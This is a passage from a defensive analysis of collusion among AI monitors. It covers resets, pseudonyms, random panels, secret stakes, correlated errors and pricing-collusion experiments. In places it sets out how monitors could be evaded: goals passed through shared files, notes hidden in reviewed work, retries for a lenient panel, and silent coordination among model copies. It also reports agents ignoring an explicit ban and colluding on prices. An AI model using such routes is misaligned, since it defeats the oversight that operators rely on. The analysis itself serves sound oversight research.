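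Agents can still pass information to later agents after their memory feature is turned off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that stored goals for a later agent, possibly a different model, to pursue. When researchers disabled the memory tool, some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files. A fresh monitor must therefore also start with a fresh file system and have no access to outside stores such as the German wiki, where a post can outlast the instance that wrote it. The operator should also be careful about training new monitors on old reviews, because the training would carry over anything collusive in them.

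Idowu and colleagues treat losing access to shared memory as a penalty for collusion. For monitors, withholding that access from the start makes more sense, because the operator doesn't have to prove collusion first.

### Pseudonyms and hidden authors

Some agents have to run for weeks, so the operator can't reset them. Giving these agents changing pseudonyms makes it harder for them to recognise one another, which lowers *q*. The operator's software gives an agent a new name for every review and shows each monitor a different name, so that two monitors can't combine what they know about the agent.

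A new name helps only if the work doesn't reveal its author. A reviewer that can identify the author from its style four times out of five has a *q* of 0.8, which is just enough to sustain silence in the example above. But copies of one model may be hard to tell apart. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. This similarity makes it difficult to repay or punish a particular instance. However, a monitor that favours copies of its own model only needs to recognise the model, and the similarity may make that easy.

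Hiding the author of a change from the monitor goes a step further. Academic journals often hide authors' names from referees, and Pei mentions refereeing as a case in which people don't know whom they are dealing with. At the hospital, the operator's software would remove the agent's name, past record and any earlier correspondence from a change before the monitor reads it.

Government agencies have a related reason to rotate their inspectors. Idowu and colleagues explain that regulators who deal with an industry for a long time can adopt its way of thinking without noticing, an effect known as cognitive capture. In the July investigation, some AI reviewers took the agents' side, which suggests that reading a single long transcript can have a similar effect. A monitor that sees only the finished change avoids this, but it does not see the agent's written reasoning, which may contain the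 best evidence of a deliberate violation. The operator can give that reasoning to a separate monitor that does not judge the code.

### Delaying and pooling feedback

An agent can't punish a report that it doesn't know about. Suppose that it learns of a partner's reports only after *k* rounds. The partner can then report something in every one of those rounds and collect 4 each time, and silence holds only if

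*d*ᵏ ≥ 0.75.

At *d* = 0.95, the agents can sustain silence if verdicts are delayed by five rounds, but not by six. If they review one another daily, releasing the verdicts weekly would be enough to prevent silence in this example.

Pooling the results hides who made the report. Suppose a group of monitors does 200 reviews a week and honestly flags 5% of them. The weekly total will be around 10 and will typically vary by about 3 by chance, so one extra report doesn't stand out. The total should cover the whole group, since a separate figure for each monitor would make it easier to identify who made the report.

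Anthropic found that agents can collude through published results alone. Its researchers had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. A market can't hide prices completely because buyers need to see them, but monitors don't need to see one another's verdicts.

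Human regulators have used the same remedy. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission suspected container shipping companies of signalling price rises through public announcements. The Commission made the companies stop publishing price intentions they weren't bound to keep, rather than fining them.

Withholding feedback also prevents monitors from learning from their mistakes, so they will repeat false alarms. People have to correct the monitors instead, by comparing verdicts with what happened later and rewriting the monitors' instructions. This is slower, but a person sees each correction before it reaches the monitors.

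People need a full history to correct monitors, so the log, which only people can read, should record which instance used each pseudonym, what it saw and what it decided. Anthropic observes that AI agents deal with one another without a reputation to lose or a colleague who remembers them. Resetting a monitor's memory prevents it from owing favours, but also means that its own record can't motivate it. The operator can make up for this by using the log to track how well each combination of model and instructions performs, and retiring the combinations that miss planted cases.

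### What a monitor without history misses

Like isolation, resets make it harder to catch a violation spread over several pieces of work. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses a benchmark that splits harmful tasks into requests that are each permissible alone but bring the harm closer. Suppose a violation consists of five such pieces and monitors flag 5% of innocent work by mistake. If five monitors without history each review one piece, they will flag at least one about 23% of the time. They would flag five innocent pieces at the same rate, so their verdicts carry no information about the violation.

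The same researchers use a second benchmark, in which an attacker inserts instructions into otherwise harmless work. On average, 1.8 of the 6.7 segments in a run contain an inserted instruction. A monitor without history has a better chance of catching these attacks, because one segment may look suspicious by itself. How much a reset weakens monitoring therefore depends on which kind of violation the operator expects.

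A short summary can replace much of the missing history. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), a guard model keeps a running note of what the user wants and of any warning signs. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a web page. The guard records that the request is simple and doesn't mention extracting secrets, then approves the step. The page turns out to contain instructions to search a colleague's inbox. With the note, the guard can compare that search with the original request instead of guessing from the search alone whether the user wanted it.

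Such a note becomes a side channel if one monitor writes it and another reads it. The operator can restrict it to a few fixed fields, or give a fresh monitor the recorded actions without the earlier verdicts. That monitor then has a record of the work but not of how the instances treated each other, which it would need to return favours.

Anthropic found that groups of AI agents are often bad at pooling what they know. Its researchers divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents and let them discuss it. The shared facts pointed to the wrong option, so the agents had to exchange the facts that only individual members knew to find the right one. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For a violation spread over many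 sessions, one well-informed monitor should therefore be more accurate than a group of monitors and less able to collude.

Sharing looks more useful when agents have to search widely. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The researchers compared them with agents that worked in parallel without contact, each on an assigned part of the code.

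| | Agents with a shared forum | Parallel agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Text processed, in tokens (word fragments) | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | about 10 | about 3 |

These figures, all for the model Mythos Preview, exaggerate the benefit of the forum. About half of the flaws the forum group found were outside the core code, to which the researchers had confined the parallel agents. Within the core code, both methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the parallel agents found nine that the forum group missed despite its much larger effort. The agents with the forum did build tools and specialise, and Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to work better than running agents in parallel in future.

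Looking for security flaws resembles a monitor's job, so the test gives a rough idea of how much isolation would hurt a monitor's performance. Isolation probably makes little difference to a monitor that checks one assigned change. It may matter more when an operator wants agents to search a whole system for problems. The operator could then let the agents share a forum but give the final decision to an instance that can't read it. But Anthropic counted flaws and did not test whether the agents would cover for one another.

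*Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model on rewards for the whole group, and its agents used a message board to post scores and build on one another's results. After training, the model reported to humans less often in two of three oversight scenarios. Because the training changed the rewards, this decline does not prove that a shared board alone reduces reporting. But it does suggest that monitors sharing a board should not also share a reward.

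### Where limits on memory work

Resets reduce a monitor's leniency more than isolation does, since the models Khullar and colleagues tested became stricter with their own work when they judged it in a fresh conversation. A monitor that has no past dealings with a peer also has less reason to protect it. Hiding the author's name probably adds little, because those models hardly reacted to being told whose work it was.

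A *reward-driven colluder* should also start reporting, because an instance that doesn't remember a favour can't return it. This is the best-supported use of the repeated game, but it rests on theory. It fails if the model covers by default for instances it has no history with.

A *goal-driven colluder* doesn't need to remember its partner, because it doesn't expect a favour in return. Resets can interrupt a plan that takes several sessions, but each new instance may start with the same goal. In the Emergence AI town that ran on Claude Opus, agents decided to contact people outside the simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept this aim through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. They also kept their memories throughout, so it is unknown whether a reset would have ended the attempt.

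The operator should assume that a capable adversary will find somewhere else to store information. The reviewed work is the hardest place to close off, because it has to remain after the review and later monitors have to read it. Even if monitors can't edit the work, the overseen agent could leave a note in it telling every fresh monitor what the previous ones had forgotten.

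## Assigning monitors at random

A note hidden in the work helps a colluding agent only if it reaches a monitor willing to act on it. An operator can make that uncertain by drawing the reviewers for each piece of work at random from a pool of monitors. The agent then can't choose its reviewers or know in advance which monitors it would have to persuade.

### How to make the draw

At the hospital, the procedure could run like this:

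1. The coding agent submits its change, and the operator's software stores a frozen copy.
2. The software draws three monitors from the pool with a random number generator that no agent can read or predict.
3. Each monitor reviews the frozen copy without learning who else is on the panel, and sends its verdict to the operator.
4. The change goes live if all three approve. A single flag sends it to a person.
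5. The software records the draw in a log that only people can read. The agent learns the result but not who reviewed its work.

The software should draw the monitors after the agent submits its work. Otherwise, an agent that discovered their names could wait to commit a violation until it had a panel it liked. The operator should use the operating system's secure random number generator, because an agent could predict the output of one seeded with the time of day or the number of the change. The software should also draw from the whole pool and wait for busy monitors to finish, so that an agent can't narrow the draw by submitting its work when only a few are free.

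Each of the 20 entries in the pool should be a different combination of model and instructions. Fresh instances of one model with the same instructions are interchangeable, so drawing among 20 of them is no better than starting one. The software can start a fresh instance of each combination it draws.

Long-running monitors differ at least in their history, and assigning them at random also makes the same two monitors deal with each other less often. If each agent in the earlier repeated game has 20 possible partners, any two of them meet in only one round in 20 on average. At a discount factor of 0.95, silence is then worth 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95, less than half the gain of 4 from reporting.

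### The chance of drawing only colluders

Suppose 5 of the 20 monitors would keep silent about a violation and the other 15 would report it. The first monitor drawn is a colluder with probability 5/20. That leaves 4 colluders among 19 monitors, and then 3 among 18, so the chance that all three collude is

5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18 = 10/1140, or about 0.9%.

If *n* monitors are drawn at random from a pool of *N* that includes *c* colluders, the probability that all *n* are colluders is C(*c*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

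| Monitors drawn from 20 | 2 colluders | 5 colluders | 10 colluders | 15 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 24% | 55% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9% | 11% | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.006% | 1.6% | 19% |

Extra monitors help a great deal while colluders are a minority, and much less once they make up most of the pool.

Hiding the panel's membership adds some deterrence. When a colluder is on a panel of three, the chance that both other members are also colluders is only 3.5% (6/171). If the colluder stays silent about a violation, an honest monitor will probably report it and make the silence look suspicious.

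Honest monitors also make mistakes. If each misses 20% of violations, the chance that a violation passes all three monitors rises from 0.9% to 5.7%, because most of the risk now comes from panels with one or two colluders. Larger panels reduce this risk but raise more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent changes, a panel of three flags 14% of them and a panel of five flags 23%.

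The draw offers little protection if an agent can try again for free. Each new attempt brings a new panel, so the chance of at least one clean pass in *m* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0088)ᵐ.

This chance is about 59% after 100 attempts, even if honest monitors catch every violation. If they miss 20% of violations, the agent's chance is already 44% after ten attempts.

Even a small penalty for failure can deter an agent that responds to rewards. If the honest monitors make no mistakes, an attempt is worthwhile only when the gain from success is more than 113 times the loss from failure. An agent that disregards penalties needs a hard limit, such as suspension after one confirmed violation. Honest agents must still be able to repair ordinary faults, so the operator can send a repaired change back to the same three entries in the pool without giving the agent another random draw.

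All these figures assume that five particular monitors collude, the other 15 do not, and one honest monitor's mistake does not make another's more likely. If all 20 instead shared a weakness that kept them silent about the same quarter of violations, the risk would stay at 25% however many monitors the operator drew. Monitors with similar training may well be closer to this case.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

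The best field evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

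Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the independent readings were above it. The false readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported 73% of plants in that range, but only 19% were there according to the independent readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four parts, each of which has a counterpart for AI monitors:

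| Change in Gujarat | Counterpart for AI monitors |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | The operator's software draws the monitors |
| Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool | The overseen agent has no influence on the monitor's score |
| Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings unannounced (*back-checks*) | A person or a separate monitor repeats a random share of reviews |
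| In the second year, pay depended on how closely readings matched the back-checks | The monitor's score depends on agreement with the repeated reviews |

Auditors at plants under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Likewise, better reports from AI monitors should improve behavior only where the operator acts on them.

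The same audit firms often worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. But the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the other changes. Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, because the sample was too small to test each one separately and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. A flat fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment also needs a fee that covers the work.

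Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from serving one plant for more than three years in a row. Reports were still false, so limiting an auditor's term seems to achieve little while the plant chooses the next auditor. A coding agent that can start its own reviewer, or ask for another when the first objects, has the same power as those plants. Taking that power away may matter more than assigning monitors at random.

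The researchers warn that the effect might fade, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. An operator who uses AI instances for back-checks should therefore choose them at random too.

### Abbink's experiment on staff rotation

In 1998, the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in offices prone to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999 working paper; 2004 journal article) tested the idea with students in Bonn, in a laboratory experiment that isolates the effect of changing partners.

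Half of the participants played firms and half played officials for 30 rounds. A firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times what the firm gave up. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

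In an earlier experiment with the same rules, the pairs had stayed together throughout. Abbink instead formed new pairs in every round:

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Manipulated decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Firms offered less, and officials who had received an offer were less likely to return the favour. Officials refused bribes about as often as before, so some of them kept the money and decided honestly.

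Similar experiments broadly agree. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but it reduced the share of bribes accepted and the number of bad decisions.

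Abbink's result has two limits that matter for AI monitors. Selfish officials would never have manipulated a decision for a stranger, because it cost them 6 talers and brought no later favour, yet officials did so in one round in seven. A model that covers for strangers by default would behave like these officials, and rotation would do little to stop it. Abbink also drew the partners from groups of only three firms and three officials, so the same two players met again in about a third of the rounds. He didn't tell the players this because he wanted them to imagine a larger pool. The effect of rotation therefore depended partly on a false belief, which a monitor with access to past assignments could correct.

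### Keeping the monitor's stake secret

The operator can randomise what a monitor stands to lose as well as which monitor does the review. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) study an agent who can bribe a monitor to destroy evidence. If the monitor's pay is random and only the monitor knows it, the agent can't tell how large a bribe to offer. In the inequality *λL* + *G* > *R*, this means that only the monitor knows *R*.

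Suppose a violation is worth 20 to the agent, and the agent loses 40 if the monitor reports it. The operator discovers half of all false reports and withholds the monitor's pay when it does. A monitor paid 40 expects to lose 20 by lying, so it accepts only a bribe above 20, which is more than the violation is worth to the agent. A fixed payment of 40 therefore prevents the violation.

Now suppose the operator tosses a coin and pays the monitor either 40 or nothing. The agent has no profitable offer left:

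| Bribe offered | Monitor paid nothing | Monitor paid 40 | Agent's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reports | Reports | −20 |
| Just above 0 | Accepts | Refuses and reports | Just below 0 |
| 10 | Accepts | Refuses and reports | −5 |
| Just above 20 | Accepts | Accepts | Just below 0 |

The average payment is now 20 instead of 40. By Ortner and Chassang's formula for the cheapest scheme, it can fall to about 12 if half the monitors get nothing and the rest get varying amounts up to 40.

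With AI monitors, the operator can vary the chance of a back-check instead of the pay. In the example, every monitor could have 40 points at stake, and the operator could privately tell half of them that it will check their verdict with probability one half, and tell the rest that it won't check. This halves the number of back-checks. The monitors have to know which group they are in. If they knew only the average chance of 25%, each would expect to lose 10 points by lying, and the agent could bribe any of them with slightly more than that and keep almost half its gain.

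Randomising pay can also make monitors more likely to accept bribes. Monitors may already differ in how reluctant they are to lie, and the agent may not know by how much. Suppose the chance that a monitor accepts is (*s*/40)², where *s* is the bribe minus the expected loss from lying. With a bribe of 20 and a fixed expected loss of 10, the chance is 6.25%. If the expected loss is instead 0 or 20 with equal probability, its average is still 10, but the chance of acceptance doubles to 12.5%. Ortner and Chassang prove that fixed pay is better whenever the distribution of reluctance curves upwards like this, and that random pay is better when it curves the other way.

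People don't follow the theory closely. Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, had 198 students play the game with a gain of 20 and a penalty of 40. In four versions of the game, the incentives should have prevented every violation, but agents still committed violations 48% to 59% of the time. Monitors took part in a cover-up in 23% to 37% of rounds. All the versions used secret random pay, so the experiment can't show whether fixed pay would have done worse. Using more frequent checks to raise the chance of detection from 50% to 75% cut cover-ups from 38% to 23% of rounds, but raising it from 25% to 37.5% had no effect.

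Two instances of the same AI model may not bargain at all. In Ortner and Chassang's bribery model, a deal breaks down because the monitor and the agent want different things. A monitor with nothing at stake can get a larger bribe by pretending to have a lot at stake, so the agent can't believe its claims. Two copies that want the same outcome have no reason to mislead each other, so the monitor can state its stake truthfully or approve the violation without asking for anything.

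Copies that each care only about their own reward could still bargain, even though they reason alike. AI agents can make deals over a private channel, as Anthropic's competing sellers did. Isolated instances can't exchange offers, so secret stakes are mainly a safeguard in case the isolation fails.

Telling a monitor that nobody will check its verdict is a serious risk, because it tells a goal-driven colluder when it can safely approve a violation. An operator who can't rule out such a monitor should keep every monitor uncertain about back-checks, even though this means doing more of them.

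### What random assignment costs

A monitor that has followed a project for months knows which parts are fragile, while a monitor drawn at random has to learn this each time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. For AI monitors, the expense is mostly computing. If judging a small change requires reading 200,000 tokens of surrounding code, a panel of three reads 600,000. A human-written description of the system would save some of this reading without passing on anything from earlier monitors.

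The operator also has to test the pool's 20 combinations of model and instructions, and retest them whenever a model changes. Variety can lower the detection rate too. If the best monitor catches 90% of violations and the other 19 catch 70%, a monitor drawn at random catches 71% on average. The operator can reserve one of the three places for the best monitor and draw the other two, though the agent will then know one member of every panel.

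### Signs that the draw has failed

Random assignment makes collusion easier to detect, because each monitor gets a fair sample of every agent's work. If a monitor is much gentler with one agent than with the rest, the difficulty of the work is unlikely to be the reason. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of all changes but only 1 of 200 from one agent, where 10 would be normal. Chance alone would produce a count this low about one time in 2,500. But with 20 agents and 20 monitors, there are 400 pairs to compare, so the operator would see at least one such result by luck about 15% of the time. The operator should therefore treat the result as a reason to test that pair with planted cases.

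Other signs point to the draw itself:

- Some monitors appear on panels far more often than the 15% that a draw of 3 from 20 should give.
- An agent often withdraws work after submitting it, or submits at unusual times. It may have learned who is on the panel.
- Suspicion scores cluster just below the level that triggers an alarm, as the false pollution readings did just below the legal limit.
- Where stakes vary at random, monitors with more at stake report more violations. This suggests that some of the others are keeping silent, although they may also be reading less carefully.

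Ortner and Chassang show that the total number of reports can fall because agents misbehave less or because monitors cover up more, so the operator can't judge from the total alone whether a new rule is working.

### Which colluders the draw can stop

Random assignment works best against a *reward-driven colluder*, because a favour is unlikely to be returned and honest monitors on the same panel can expose one that stays silent. The results from Gujarat and Bonn support this, though the subjects were human auditors and students.

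A panel of three monitors chosen at random will often include a strict one, although random assignment does not make a lenient monitor stricter. This advantage disappears if the whole pool is lenient towards the same kind of work.

The sampling formula applies to a *goal-driven colluder* as well as a bribed one, because the draw doesn't depend on motive. Five such monitors in a pool of 20 will rarely take every seat on a panel, however much they are willing to sacrifice. This protection lasts only if the operator limits the number of attempts and keeps colluders a minority.

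A capable adversary would try to undermine those two conditions. It could disguise each violation as an honest mistake, so that a failed attempt goes unpunished and it can try again months later. It would also try to learn or influence the outcome of the draw. If the adversary is the model itself and the operator has filled the pool with copies of it, it needs neither tactic, because all 20 monitors will collude and every panel will approve the violation.

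## When monitors agree without communicating

Copies of one model can all approve the same violation without exchanging messages or identifying the other panel members. They process the same material in the same way, so each can predict that the others will reach the same conclusion. Isolation, memory resets and random draws don't prevent this because they don't change how the copies reason.

### How one copy predicts another

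People can also coordinate without talking, though less reliably. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without arranging it beforehand, and many picked Grand Central Station at noon. He called such an obvious choice a *focal point*. Approval is a natural focal point for monitors trying to match one another, because a monitor can flag a change for many reasons but approve it in only one way.

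A copy can ask what it would do itself instead of guessing what others will find obvious, as strangers must. Some decision theorists also argue that a copy should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other copies will choose, so if it keeps silent, the others are probably keeping silent too.

Suppose two copies of a monitor review the same change, which contains a violation, and neither can see the other's verdict. Each gains 3 points if the violation goes through. The operator gives 5 points to a monitor that reports alone, and 1 point to each if both report.

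| | The other copy keeps silent | The other copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep silent | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 5 | 1 |

A monitor that takes the other's choice as given will report, because reporting earns more points whatever the other does. A monitor that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's may stay silent. If the copies choose alike with probability *p*, silence earns 3*p* points on average and reporting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so silence is better once *p* exceeds about 71%. At *p* = 0.95, the operator would have to raise the reward for a lone report from 5 points to more than 38 to make reporting better. Rewarding matching reports takes far fewer points. If each copy got 4 points when both reported, reporting would be better at any *p*.

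Opponents of this reasoning object that one copy's verdict can't influence the other's, so a copy that keeps silent gives up points. Supporters answer that if both copies accept the objection, they end up with 1 point each instead of 3. An operator needs to find out which way its own monitors reason, but doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute.

### Shared blind spots

Copies of a model can also approve the same violation because none of them noticed it. If the model never learned to look for a missing access check, every copy will overlook it, and from outside their approvals will look just like collusion. Anderson also describes how something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, could make many agents misbehave at once without a common plan.

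The operator can try two tests to tell a blind spot from deliberate matching:

- Show a fresh copy the same code in an unrelated task and ask what is wrong with it. If it finds the flaw, the monitor's approval needs another explanation than a blind spot, which could still be leniency.
- Change what the monitors believe about the panel. Deliberate matching depends on who else is reviewing, so a model that reports more often when it expects unlike colleagues is probably matching. A blind spot stays the same.

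A model that recognises the tests could pass both. Better training can remove a blind spot but may not change a model that keeps silent on purpose, so the two problems may need different fixes. In either case the violation goes live, and the risk calculation is the same.

### What correlation does to a panel

Suppose each monitor fails to report 25% of violations, and the operator draws three from a large pool. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail to report a given violation is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. If a shared weakness makes them always fail on the same violations, the chance is 25%.

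Most pools will fall between these extremes. The *pairwise correlation* *ρ* measures how far two monitors' failures coincide, from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for identical ones. A standard model for this, the beta-binomial distribution, assumes that some violations are much easier to miss than others. Once *k* monitors have missed a violation, the chance that the next one also misses it is

(0.25(1 − *ρ*) + *kρ*) / (1 − *ρ* + *kρ*).

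At *ρ* = 0.3, the first monitor misses 25% of violations. The second misses 47.5% of those that the first missed, and the third misses 59.6% of those that got past both. Multiplying these rates shows that all three miss 7.1% of violations, more than four times the share that three independent monitors would all miss.

| Monitors drawn | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
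| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 25% |

At a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors are only slightly safer than three independent ones. An operator with three similar monitors would therefore gain more from making them less alike than from adding a few more of the same kind.

### Drexler's argument and the reply

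Researchers disagree about whether an operator can keep very capable systems from colluding at all. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that it is fairly easy. He considers question-answering systems of superhuman ability, some of which propose answers while others criticise them, and lists the conditions that help or hinder collusion. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement, adds the row on communication:

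| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails |
| Likeness | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of all this | Common to everyone | Incomplete |

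Drexler adds that designers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. Different systems produce a better range of answers, critics catch mistakes, and a fixed model that starts each problem without memory gives stable results.

When systems decide independently and a single refusal exposes a cover-up, adding more systems makes the cover-up less likely to succeed. If each system would join with probability 90%, all three in a group of three will join 73% of the time, but all 20 in a group of 20 will join only 12% of the time. A cover-up among 20 is then worth attempting only if the gain from success is more than seven times the loss from exposure.

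Critics reply that 20 systems much cleverer than their operator will look for the outcome that is best for all of them, which is rarely mutual betrayal. Each could model the range of systems it might face and cooperate if enough of them seem likely to do the same. Even systems with different goals could all gain by removing the operator's control and sharing the benefits. On this view, the systems' decisions are correlated. The chance that all 20 join is 12% if they decide independently, 55% at a correlation of 0.3, and 90% at full correlation.

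Drexler anticipated a version of this reply. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an almost isolated system could infer that others like itself exist and decide to collude with them. But he answers that such a system would also infer that the operator uses systems unlike itself, including critics whose job is to expose it, and would conclude that deception is too risky.

Drexler assumes that the operator controls what information each system receives, and that systems with different training and roles end up with different aims. His claim that some designs prevent collusion can be true even if many designs fail. The critics assume that the systems care about something beyond their assigned tasks and can predict one another without contact. Such prediction is plausible for copies of a model but much less certain for systems that know little about each other's design. An operator who relies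 on Drexler's argument should therefore count all copies of a model as one monitor.

Some people accept the argument for large, carefully designed groups but expect two very capable systems to collude if left alone with each other. A single monitor reviewing a single agent, as at the hospital, is the weakest arrangement on this view too.

### How alike language models are

Drexler's case depends on systems that differ from one another, but today's language models differ less than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random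 guessing.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed. If this trend continues, using monitors from different developers will help less as models improve. Models with different company names may also be less independent than they appear. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

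The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the agreement may not all be error.

Three papers from 2026 studied panels of models that judge text, which is closer to a monitor's work: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops. All three estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, a common formula is

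*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

| | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.13 to 0.28 in smaller panels | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The formula's result can't exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.36 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The formula describes how much an average of votes varies, and doesn't directly give the chance that every judge is wrong. In the nine-judge panel, all nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one.

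The papers differ on how much it helps to mix model families, meaning groups of related models. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. In the earlier example with three monitors, moving from 0.53 to 0.34 would cut the risk of a unanimous miss from 12.5% to 8.0%, still far above the 1.6% for independent monitors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. It found a clear difference between families on one dataset, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.4 independent ones.

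None of these models had an obvious reason to withhold information, so the figures measure blind spots. Failures to report could be much more strongly correlated among models that withhold information on purpose.

### Price collusion without messages

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides evidence of models settling on a collusive choice in a pricing experiment. Two copies of a small reasoning model from DeepSeek acted as rival sellers for 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. The researchers measured collusion by the sellers' profits, on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (what the two would earn acting as a monopoly).

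| | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition | $1.47 | 0 |
| Full collusion | $1.93 | 1 |
| DeepSeek model, told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek model, also told to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, told to maximise profit | $1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4, also told to avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0.00 |

Instructing the DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised prices almost to the monopoly level while profits fell. Riemer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of poorer reasoning rather than better collusion. In slides on the work, they say that agents like these tend to collude regardless of their prompt, but in their own test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned to the competitive price when they told it to.

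The researchers also had the DeepSeek model act as a warden that could fine the sellers. The average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64, well within the margin of error. They had told the warden to keep the fines small, so the result is weak evidence that a model is lenient toward copies of itself.

A further experiment tested whether monitors could detect collusion from an agent's written reasoning. The researchers identified a pattern in the DeepSeek model's internal activity that distinguished collusive from competitive moments, then strengthened or weakened it while the model was reasoning. At one extreme, the profit gain fell to 0.01, and at the other it rose to 0.78. Seven models from several developers then read the reasoning and estimated how likely collusion was. Their yes-or-no judgements had a correlation of 0.025 with the strength of the change, indistinguishable from zero. When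 they gave scores from 1 to 10, six of the seven rated the most competitive agents as more collusive than the most collusive ones. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave the most competitive agents 7.6 and the most collusive 3.2. A panel of models from different developers can therefore be wrong in the same direction.

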